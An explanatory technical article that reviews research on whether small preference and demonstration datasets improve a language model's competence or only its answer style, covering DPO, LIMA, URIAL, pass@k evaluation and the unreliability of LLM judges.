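# Do Small Preference Datasets Change a Language Model's Competence or Only Its Answer Style?

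## What counts as style, and what counts as competence?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers collect prompts with two answers each, mark one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and adjust the model so that its own answers become more like the chosen ones. A prompt with its two answers is called a preference pair. Some developers use hundreds of thousands of pairs, while others use a small preference dataset, which here means about 1,000 to 10,000 pairs. That is a tiny amount of data compared with the text the model trained on earlier. In both cases, people and automated judges tend to prefer the model's answers after preference training to its answers before.

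There is disagreement about why people prefer the answers of a model trained on preference data. The model may get more answers right, or its answers may have become longer, tidier and more confident but still contain the same mistakes. Style means length, layout, tone and wording, which can all vary without changing whether an answer is correct. Competence means the ability to produce correct or well-supported answers to new problems, measured by a standard that doesn't depend on style.

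### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. It may continue a question with five more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

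Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the standard fix in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from the base model GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations, on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model to predict those rankings, and used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs with a high predicted reward.

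The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A model less than a hundredth of the size probably didn't know more, so people must sometimes prefer a model's answers for reasons other than how much it knows. Some researchers go much further, claiming that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, which is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

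Results from demonstrations don't necessarily carry over to preference pairs. A demonstration gives the model an answer to copy, while a pair moves it toward whatever distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta whose answers contained 5.9 bold section headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversed pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal counts left it at 6.1.

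No answer in those pairs had more than three headings, so the model went far beyond anything in its training data. This is a risk for any preference dataset whose pairs happen to differ in layout. But the same mechanism can also improve quality. Geng and colleagues trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of answers from weaker models, selected from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with tens of thousands of prompts. SFT on the chosen answers cut the model's average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while preference training on the same pairs raised it slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

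The two answers in a real preference pair usually differ in more than one respect. In an invented example, the prompt asks how many packs of 12 pencils a teacher must buy so that 50 pupils get one each. The rejected answer is "50 ÷ 12 is about 4, so 4 packs." The chosen answer is "Four packs contain 48 pencils, which leaves two pupils without one. The teacher therefore needs a fifth pack. **Answer: 5 packs.**"

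The chosen answer is correct, but it is also more than twice as long, shows its working and ends on a bold line. The label records only which answer won, not why. A model trained on a few thousand pairs like this might get better at rounding up, or it might pick up a habit of writing two sentences and a bold line. Both outcomes fit the labels equally well. Pairs in which the short answer is right and the long one is wrong would settle which it had learned, but more pairs of the same kind would not.

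### The DPO loss

Much of the work on preference pairs skips the separate reward model and uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

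The symbols are less frightening than they look:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (w for "win") and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for "lose"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$. The $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training changes.
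- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that stays fixed throughout. It is normally the SFT model from which the training starts.
- $s(y)$ compares the two models on one answer. It is positive if training has made that answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- $\beta$ controls how tightly the reference model holds the new one back. A larger value allows less drift. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarisation task.

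At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss also falls to 0.63 if the chosen answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's falls to an eighth of its starting value. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, and a model can widen that gap while the chosen answer becomes less likely.

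Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method without this weighting, the model responded to summary requests by repeating the word "when" over and over.

The formula has no term for truth, so the loss rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, whether that is correctness or length. Length also affects the loss directly, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists length and style among the shortcuts that models exploit under this kind of training.

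### Style, elicitation and new capability

Training can change a model's style without changing its competence. It can also make the model reliably use an ability that it already had but rarely showed, which is called elicitation. The most ambitious goal is a new capability, meaning that the model solves problems the earlier model could not solve even with many attempts or good prompting.

Elicitation can look a lot like learning. In the theoretical paper *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?" "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both fine answers, and one training example may be enough to tell the model which kind the user wants. Its score then jumps, although its arithmetic hasn't improved. They also point out that, before training, a model that has an ability but doesn't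 show it can get the same score as a model that lacks it.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, limit elicitation to what they call accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of samples and search. Without that practical limit, almost any behaviour would qualify, because a language model gives almost any string of words some probability above zero. They class many forms of format control and instruction following as things a model can already do reliably, which training only makes more consistent. Other correct answers appear only with repeated sampling, and training that makes them common can produce a very large benchmark gain and still count as elicitation.

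The mathematics behind DPO points the same way. Its loss comes from a problem whose ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward that the preferences imply. The new model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied up or down. Say the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and a popular wrong answer 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward advantage of about 0.4 is enough to make the two equally likely. An answer with a probability of practically zero needs an enormous advantage to get anywhere.

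The formula does not prove that DPO can never create a capability. It describes a perfect optimum for each prompt separately, but real training changes shared parameters using a few thousand prompts. Experiments are needed to determine how those changes affect answers to other prompts.

Competence also includes grounding, which means that an answer depends on evidence such as a known fact, a supplied document or an image. If someone asks what colour the school bus in a photo is, a model may correctly answer "yellow" without using the photo. Ouyang and colleagues measured one form of grounding on tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A judge who hasn't read the source document can easily miss such a difference. A more direct test is to remove or swap the evidence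 and see whether the answer changes.

### A worked example

The main tool for telling elicitation from new capability is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With k = 1, it is ordinary single-try accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave the measure its usual form. Its model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100, so it could solve many more problems than its single-try accuracy showed.

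The numbers in this example are invented. A model attempts 100 maths problems, solving 20 on the first try and 60 at least once in 64 tries. Developers then train it on a few thousand preference pairs. An LLM judge (a language model that compares other models' answers) picks the new model's answers 70% of the time, so its win rate is 70%.

| Invented scenario | Win rate against old model | pass@1 | pass@64 |
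|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20 | 60 |
| Only the win rate changes | 70% | 20 | 60 |
| First-try accuracy rises | 70% | 50 | 60 |
| Coverage rises too | 70% | 50 | 75 |

If only the win rate changes, the model is no better at these problems. The most likely explanation is a change in style, though the answers may have improved on other prompts the judge saw. If pass@1 rises to 50 while pass@64 stays at 60, the model now solves on the first try problems it used to solve only occasionally, which is elicitation. If pass@64 rises to 75, the model now solves at least 15 problems that it previously failed in all 64 tries, which is evidence of a new capability. The win rate is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them.

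Each pair of outcomes has its own test. Scoring first tries against an answer key distinguishes a change of style from elicitation. Giving the old model many tries at the problems the new model solves distinguishes elicitation from a new capability. Pass@64 is enough to distinguish a change of style from a new capability, because a change of style leaves it at 60.

An automatic grader has to find the final answer in the text, so a model that puts the right number in an unexpected place scores zero. Training the model to finish with "Answer: 5" raises pass@1 even if it learns no mathematics. In a toy model by Donoway and colleagues, format improves quickly and ability later. They recommend scoring only the answer itself, or converting all outputs to one format before scoring.

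### Where pass@k goes wrong

If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so evaluators draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct samples out of 200, the estimate for pass@64 is 54%.

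Pass@64 can miss problems that a model is able to solve, because it allows only 64 tries. Suppose the old model solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 tries. Its chance of at least one success in 64 tries is 27%. If training raises the rate to once in 20, that chance rises to 96%. Over a set of such problems, pass@64 would rise sharply even though the old model could already solve all of them. A rise from 60 to 75 therefore needs a follow-up test that gives the old model several hundred or several thousand tries at the newly solved problems.

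More tries also mean more lucky guesses. A program that picked at random among 30 possible answers would score 3% on pass@1 and 89% on pass@64. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and the starting model reached 100% with 8,192 tries. They propose Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the samples is correct. On a harder version of the test, the starting model looked better than the models trained from it at very large k, but its coverage dropped sharply once they required just 2.5% of samples to be correct.

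Guessing doesn't explain every correct answer, however. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, took the hardest GSM8K problems that a base model could solve, those with accuracy below 5%, and read the solutions by hand. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems. In programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, they consider guessing nearly impossible.

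Reading by hand is slow, so some researchers use a language model to judge the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines CoT-Pass@k, which counts a sample only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. This is sensible, but it requires a judge that can detect bad reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) altered one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions. Their three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered copies.

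Test settings and chance also affect scores. Taşaltı and colleagues raised pass@64 by more than fifty points by letting the model write for longer, because a model that runs out of room before it states an answer scores zero. Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature (the setting for how random the output is) for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. With only 100 problems, chance alone moves a score by about five points either way, so a rise from 60 to 63 would be weak evidence of improvement.

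Finally, the comparison must include the model from just before the training being tested. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a small chat model on 1,500 GSM8K problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with SFT on its own correct answers. On hard competition problems, the reinforcement-learning version beat the SFT version at pass@1, but neither beat the original model. For DPO, the starting model is usually the SFT model, and comparing against the base model instead would also credit DPO with the effects of SFT.

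Coverage can also shrink. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole pass@k curve, from k = 1 to k = 256, because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions.

### The benchmarks

Six public tests come up again and again in this debate:

- GSM8K has grade-school maths word problems, each with a single numerical answer.
- MATH has competition problems at five levels of difficulty; many studies use a sample of 500 called MATH-500.
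- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams.
- IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
- TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions.
- AlpacaEval has an LLM judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed rival; its second version adds a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the win rate if both models' answers were equally long.

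GSM8K, MATH and MMLU have answer keys, so they count as tests of competence, subject to the caveat about format. AlpacaEval measures which responses a judge prefers. IFEval is harder to classify. Keeping to a word limit concerns layout and length, but the user asked for it, and a program can check whether the response complies.

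## Why do some researchers think alignment mainly teaches style?

In this debate, "alignment" means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, whether it uses demonstrations or preferences. By early 2023, developers were aligning models with tens of thousands to millions of examples. That May, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from Meta, reported that 1,000 demonstrations could be enough. The paper took this as support for what it named the superficial alignment hypothesis. In the paper's version, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" in conversations with people.

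Pretraining text contains encyclopaedia articles, forum arguments, exam papers and patient explanations, and a base model can continue any of them. On this view, alignment trains the model to write the patient explanations. The team also made a testable prediction that if alignment is mostly about style, developers should be able to "sufficiently tune" a pretrained model with a "rather small set of examples".

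### A thousand demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues used SFT to train LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with answers. They used no preference pairs or reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

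The LIMA dataset was built to teach one style of answer across varied prompts. Its Stack Exchange portion includes only well-rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters, with none in the first person. Many of the answers the researchers wrote themselves acknowledge the question before answering it.

Crowd workers saw 300 prompts, each with an answer from the new model (also called LIMA) and one from a rival. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%, which is still a surprisingly good result for 1,000 training examples. By the same measure, LIMA matched or beat Anthropic's Claude in 46% of cases, Google's Bard in 58% and DaVinci003 in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT.

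The comparison with Alpaca is more informative than the one with GPT-4, because GPT-4 and LIMA come from different base models and a gap between them could have many causes. The team trained Alpaca from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as LIMA, using 52,000 demonstrations, and the workers still tended to prefer LIMA.

To find out what mattered in the data, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA with 7 billion parameters on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6:

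- **Quantity:** using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise the score.
- **Diversity:** 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange worked better than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question.
- **Quality:** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored about half a point higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones.

The filter removed short answers and chatty first-person ones as well as badly rated ones, so style could account for some or all of the half-point difference in the quality result.

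LIMA's original training examples were all single exchanges, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues and trained it again, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model how to hold a conversation, so the researchers concluded that it had learned this during pretraining.

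### The missing benchmarks

All of these results depend on people or models judging chat answers. The LIMA paper reported no scores on standard tests such as MMLU. In a forum discussion titled *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a critic called the results "unusually bare" for that reason. The critic also pointed out that nobody had defined "sufficiently". LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, which could count as sufficient or as far too low, depending on the standard used.

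Six months later, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) reported benchmark results for LIMA's data in *LIMIT*. They trained two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared them with the same models trained on 56,000 to 59,000 "Instruct" examples, which mostly have short, trivia-like answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the models trained on LIMA's data, but those models did worse on a collection of 34 benchmarks that included MMLU.

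The team then trained models on random samples of 1,000 to 5,000 Instruct examples. These models matched the one trained on the full Instruct dataset on the benchmarks but scored poorly when GPT-4 judged their answers. A model trained on a mix of 1,000 examples from each source did well on both. Small datasets were therefore enough, as the corollary predicts, but each mainly helped on the kind of test it resembled. Even the benchmark gap may be partly due to format, because LIMA's data trains a model to write several paragraphs, while the benchmarks require a word or a letter.

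In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger retest, with results for ten base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each model on ten different datasets, with 1,000 demonstrations per dataset, and evaluated them on 12 benchmarks. LIMA's hand-picked examples gave no substantial gains over random samples from Alpaca and UltraChat, two large collections of machine-written answers. This is evidence against the idea that LIMA worked because its examples were carefully curated.

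The idea that a thousand examples can achieve a lot held up better. In three models that the team also trained on 20,000 examples, the extra data brought no consistent gain in accuracy. Data that the base model could already predict well also tended to help most, which fits the view that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining. But 1,000 maths examples raised scores on MATH and GSM8K in particular, which a change of tone alone would not do.

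### Comparing two models token by token

LIMA's evidence for the hypothesis is indirect: the training was small, so its effect must have been shallow. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the effect itself. Their main example was Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which Meta had aligned with SFT and then RLHF, using far more preference data than a few thousand pairs. The comparison works like this:

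1. Give a question to the aligned model and record its answer, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the question plus the aligned model's answer up to that point.
3. Find where the aligned model's next token ranks in the base model's own predictions.
4. Call the position "unshifted" if the token ranks first, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

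Over 1,000 questions, the base and aligned models had the same top choice of token at 77.7% of positions. The aligned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions, so most of the differences were small.

The shifted tokens were mostly words like "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", the "1" that opens a numbered list, and refusal words such as "sorry". Words that carried information had usually not shifted. In one answer, for example, the base model already ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Lin and colleagues found similar words in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, two models aligned with SFT only, so a model doesn't need preference data to pick up this vocabulary.

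In the second step, the base model only continues text that the aligned model has written, so the method can miss differences in how the two models would answer on their own. In the invented pencil problem from earlier, suppose the base model is given "Four packs contain 48 pencils, which leaves two pupils without one. The teacher therefore needs a". Almost any language model would continue with "fifth", so the method would count that position as unshifted, although the aligned model had done all the reasoning. On its own, the base model might still have written "so 4 packs".

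### Three examples and no training

A fairer test is to let the base model write the whole answer. Lin and colleagues did this with a method called URIAL, which changes no weights. It adds a 1,011-token prompt before the user's question, containing general instructions and three sample questions with answers. The sample answers open with a friendly sentence, use numbered points where that suits the question, and finish with a summary.

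The team tested this on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored their safety. The averages were:

| Base model | Plain template, no examples | URIAL | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B's factuality score rose from 3.14 to 4.16 with a 671-word prompt, which is too short to contain much knowledge. Either the prompt got the model to use facts it already had, or GPT-4 rated the answers higher because they were tidier. The evaluation had no answer key, which could have shown which explanation was right.

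The open models were weak at coding and maths with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues thought those tasks might still need training. They also found a case where training did harm. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly said it had become Meta, while the SFT version said it had not. This is only one question, but if training had changed only style, the answer would still have been correct.

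URIAL's results looked weaker when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. On the first turn, URIAL beat the official aligned model only for Llama-2-70B and one version of Mistral-7B, both of which the original study had tested. With Llama-3-70B, URIAL scored 7.71 on the first turn and the aligned model scored 8.96. On the second turn, URIAL scored 5.09 and the aligned model 8.51, perhaps because all three of URIAL's sample conversations stop after one answer.

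The same team found that much of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings, which always take the most probable token and penalise repetition. With those settings, a newer Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis in one way, because it shows that a base model can be a passable assistant with almost no help. But it also means that the three examples account for less of URIAL's success.

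*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports that, with a suitable prompt, Llama 2 and Mistral base models wrote answers very similar to those of their aligned versions. According to the study, aligned answers are longer partly because one answer often combines useful points that the base model spreads over several shorter ones.

### From "few examples suffice" to "only style was learned"

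Put together, the argument from small data runs roughly as follows:

1. A thousand demonstrations contain very little information compared with the pretraining text.
2. A model trained on them gives answers that people often rate as highly as those of models trained on far more.
3. Answers that people rate highly show that the model is competent.
4. A thousand demonstrations are too few to teach that competence, so it must come from pretraining.
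5. Therefore the demonstrations taught the model nothing but style.

Nobody disputes that a thousand examples is a small dataset, but the argument has two weak points. High ratings don't necessarily show that a model is competent, and even if its competence comes from pretraining, alignment could still teach more than style.

Human raters can miss serious factual errors. In the same month as LIMA, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's conversations and answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, one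 of these models followed the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the facts wrong throughout, which crowd workers could not easily notice. LIMA's 43% also came from crowd workers' ratings, on 300 prompts, so it could contain errors of the same kind.

Even if LIMA was as competent as its ratings suggest, and its competence came from pretraining, fine-tuning may have taught it more than style, because training can also elicit an ability that the base model rarely used. A small dataset can have a large effect of this kind, as Gudibande and colleagues themselves found. When they trained models on 6,000 examples resembling Natural Questions, accuracy on that test rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. Format alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since the models saw three sample questions with answers before each test question. LIMA's training on 30 dialogues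 looks like another case, because keeping track of a conversation over several turns involves more than layout or tone.

The researcher Nathan Lambert prefers this reading. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares alignment to a Formula 1 season, in which a team keeps roughly the same chassis and engine but gains a lot of speed by working on everything else. His group raised one model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining. He agrees that LIMA showed how much a few examples can change a model, but he complains that gains on chat evaluations don't always carry over to harder tasks.

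Training may change more than style even if it changes only a few tokens, and those are words like "However", so a defender of the hypothesis can't rely on token counts alone. "However" can open a polite disclaimer or the correction of a mistake. Lin and colleagues themselves list it among the words that stop a model from giving harmful or inaccurate information.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured how much a few tokens can affect a model's accuracy. The team compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The two models' predictions were nearly identical at over 98% of positions. The team then had the base model solve problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the predictions differed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per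 answer, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to more than 25%, the trained model's level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's answers cut accuracy from about 25% to 8%.

Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader. Where the two models differed strongly, more than 90% of the trained model's top choices were already among the base model's top three, so Lin and colleagues' method would have labelled nearly all of those positions unshifted or marginal. The model was trained with reinforcement learning rather than on preference pairs, and preference training may work differently. But the experiment is a counterexample to the assumption that changing a few plausible tokens can change only style.

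Later studies have also found limits to the superficial view of alignment. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that a model with only the superficial changes still scored below the aligned model on grade-school maths and TruthfulQA, and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reached a similar view about reasoning. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal definition and points out that the original hypothesis left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so critics could say it had failed whenever scores on maths and other tasks kept rising with more data.

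## Does performance stop improving after a thousand examples?

If alignment mainly teaches a format, a model's scores should jump early and then level off, because it shouldn't need 10,000 examples to learn to write in steps and put the answer at the end. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this on objective benchmarks in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* and found that scores kept rising well past a thousand examples. Two years later, Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied that rising scores are compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis if it is properly defined.

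### Training on 100 to 10,000 demonstrations

Raghavendra and colleagues started from base models in the Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral families. They trained separate copies on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, stopping when a dataset ran out. They used SFT throughout, with no preference pairs. There were four tasks:

- maths, with 7,500 training problems from GSM8K;
- multi-hop questions, which need two facts in a row (such as which government post the star of a certain film held), with 2,700 examples from a dataset called SubQA;
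- programming, with 10,000 examples and a test called HumanEval+;
- instruction following, tested on IFEval, with either 5,000 examples from Conifer, whose prompts pile up detailed constraints, or 15,000 from Dolly, whose prompts are ordinary requests.

The scores roughly followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of demonstrations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on maths, $b$ is 7.66, so ten times as much data multiplies the score by $10^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.35. The fitted curves for that model give these scores:

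| Task | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 36% | 48% | 62% |
| Multi-hop questions | 21% | 28% | 32% |
| Programming | 33% | 36% | 40% |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 38% | 43% | 49% |

Performance keeps improving after a thousand examples, by another 14 points in maths, but the gains shrink a lot. A hundred more maths examples add about 0.6 points at 1,000 examples and about 0.1 at 7,500. In programming, 9,000 extra examples add only four points. A supporter of the hypothesis could reasonably say that most of the improvement comes early.

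The exact shape of the curves is uncertain. Each is based on about five training sizes, and the maths curve would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples, which is impossible. The multi-hop test has only 100 questions, and its curve gives 28% at 1,000 examples, where another of the team's experiments measured 36%. But the argument depends only on the scores continuing to rise. To check whether the maths gains depended on test questions leaking into the pretraining data, the team repeated the test on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, and found a similar trend.

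The kind of data matters as much as the amount. On the fitted curves, training on 1,000 Conifer examples gives a higher IFEval score than training on 15,000 Dolly examples, which makes sense because IFEval tests how well a model follows constraints. The kind of data may also explain why Harada and colleagues saw no consistent gain from 20,000 examples, since no single training set resembles all 12 of their benchmarks.

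Performance also depends on the base model. With 100 maths examples, the fitted curve for Llama-3-70B is at 53%, and the 8B model needs more than 2,000 examples to reach that level. Within each task, a base model that started ahead stayed ahead. This part of the study supports the hypothesis, or at least its emphasis on pretraining.

### The judge that preferred wrong answers

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared LIMA's data with task-specific data. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and other copies on 1,000 demonstrations for a particular test. GPT-4o compared the answers using the LIMA study's judging prompt.

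| Test | Accuracy, LIMA-trained | Accuracy, task-trained | Judge prefers LIMA-trained | Judge prefers task-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

The GSM8K result is startling. The maths-trained model was right three times as often, and it won about one comparison in 400.

The table implies that GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least about 16% of the problems. The maths-trained model was right and the LIMA-trained model wrong on at least 32% of problems, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer on about 84%. Even if the remaining 16% all fell within that 32%, GPT-4o would have chosen the wrong answer on the other half of the 32%.

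The likely reason is style. The maths-trained model had learned GSM8K's terse layout, which alternates sub-questions with lines of arithmetic and ends with four hash signs and a number, while the LIMA-trained model answered like a chatbot. But a chatty style doesn't always win. On SubQA the judge preferred the more accurate model by a wide margin, perhaps because a wrong name is easier to notice than a wrong step in a calculation.

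Some of the accuracy gap on GSM8K may also come from format. Only the maths-trained model had been trained to end its answers with four hash signs, and a grader that looks for them would miss some correct answers from the other model. This is unlikely to explain all 32 points. It is safer to conclude that a win rate on maths problems can favour the less accurate model, even when the judge is a strong model.

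### Can a language model label reasoning errors?

A rising score doesn't show what is improving, so Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama-3 models gave before training, after 100 examples, after 1,000, and after the whole dataset. GPT-4o then labelled each wrong answer for formatting errors, reasoning errors and, in maths, arithmetic errors. It used a separate prompt for each label, so one answer could have more than one label.

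Formatting errors fell with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. In the invented pencil problem, a model trained on 100 examples would write out the question of how many packs the teacher needs, divide 50 by 12, and give the wrong answer, 4, in the right format. Someone who only glanced at the page might think the model had already learned maths, but it would need many more examples to reliably answer 5.

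This explanation is plausible, but the labels are weaker evidence for it than they seem. GPT-4o saw only wrong answers, and in maths the prompt for reasoning errors stated that the response was incorrect, while the prompt for formatting errors did not. A wrong answer with no formatting or arithmetic errors must contain a reasoning error, so the number of reasoning errors will rise and fall with the total number of mistakes almost automatically. The study reports an r² of 0.98 between the two in maths, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, but it compared only four stages, and formatting errors reached 0.93.

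GPT-4o also makes mistakes when marking solutions. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to find the first wrong step in a solution, or to report that there was none. On GSM8K problems, GPT-4o scored 79.2 out of 100 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 93.2, on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. Human experts found the task difficult too. When a GSM8K solution contained an error, the first three experts agreed on its location only two-thirds of the time.

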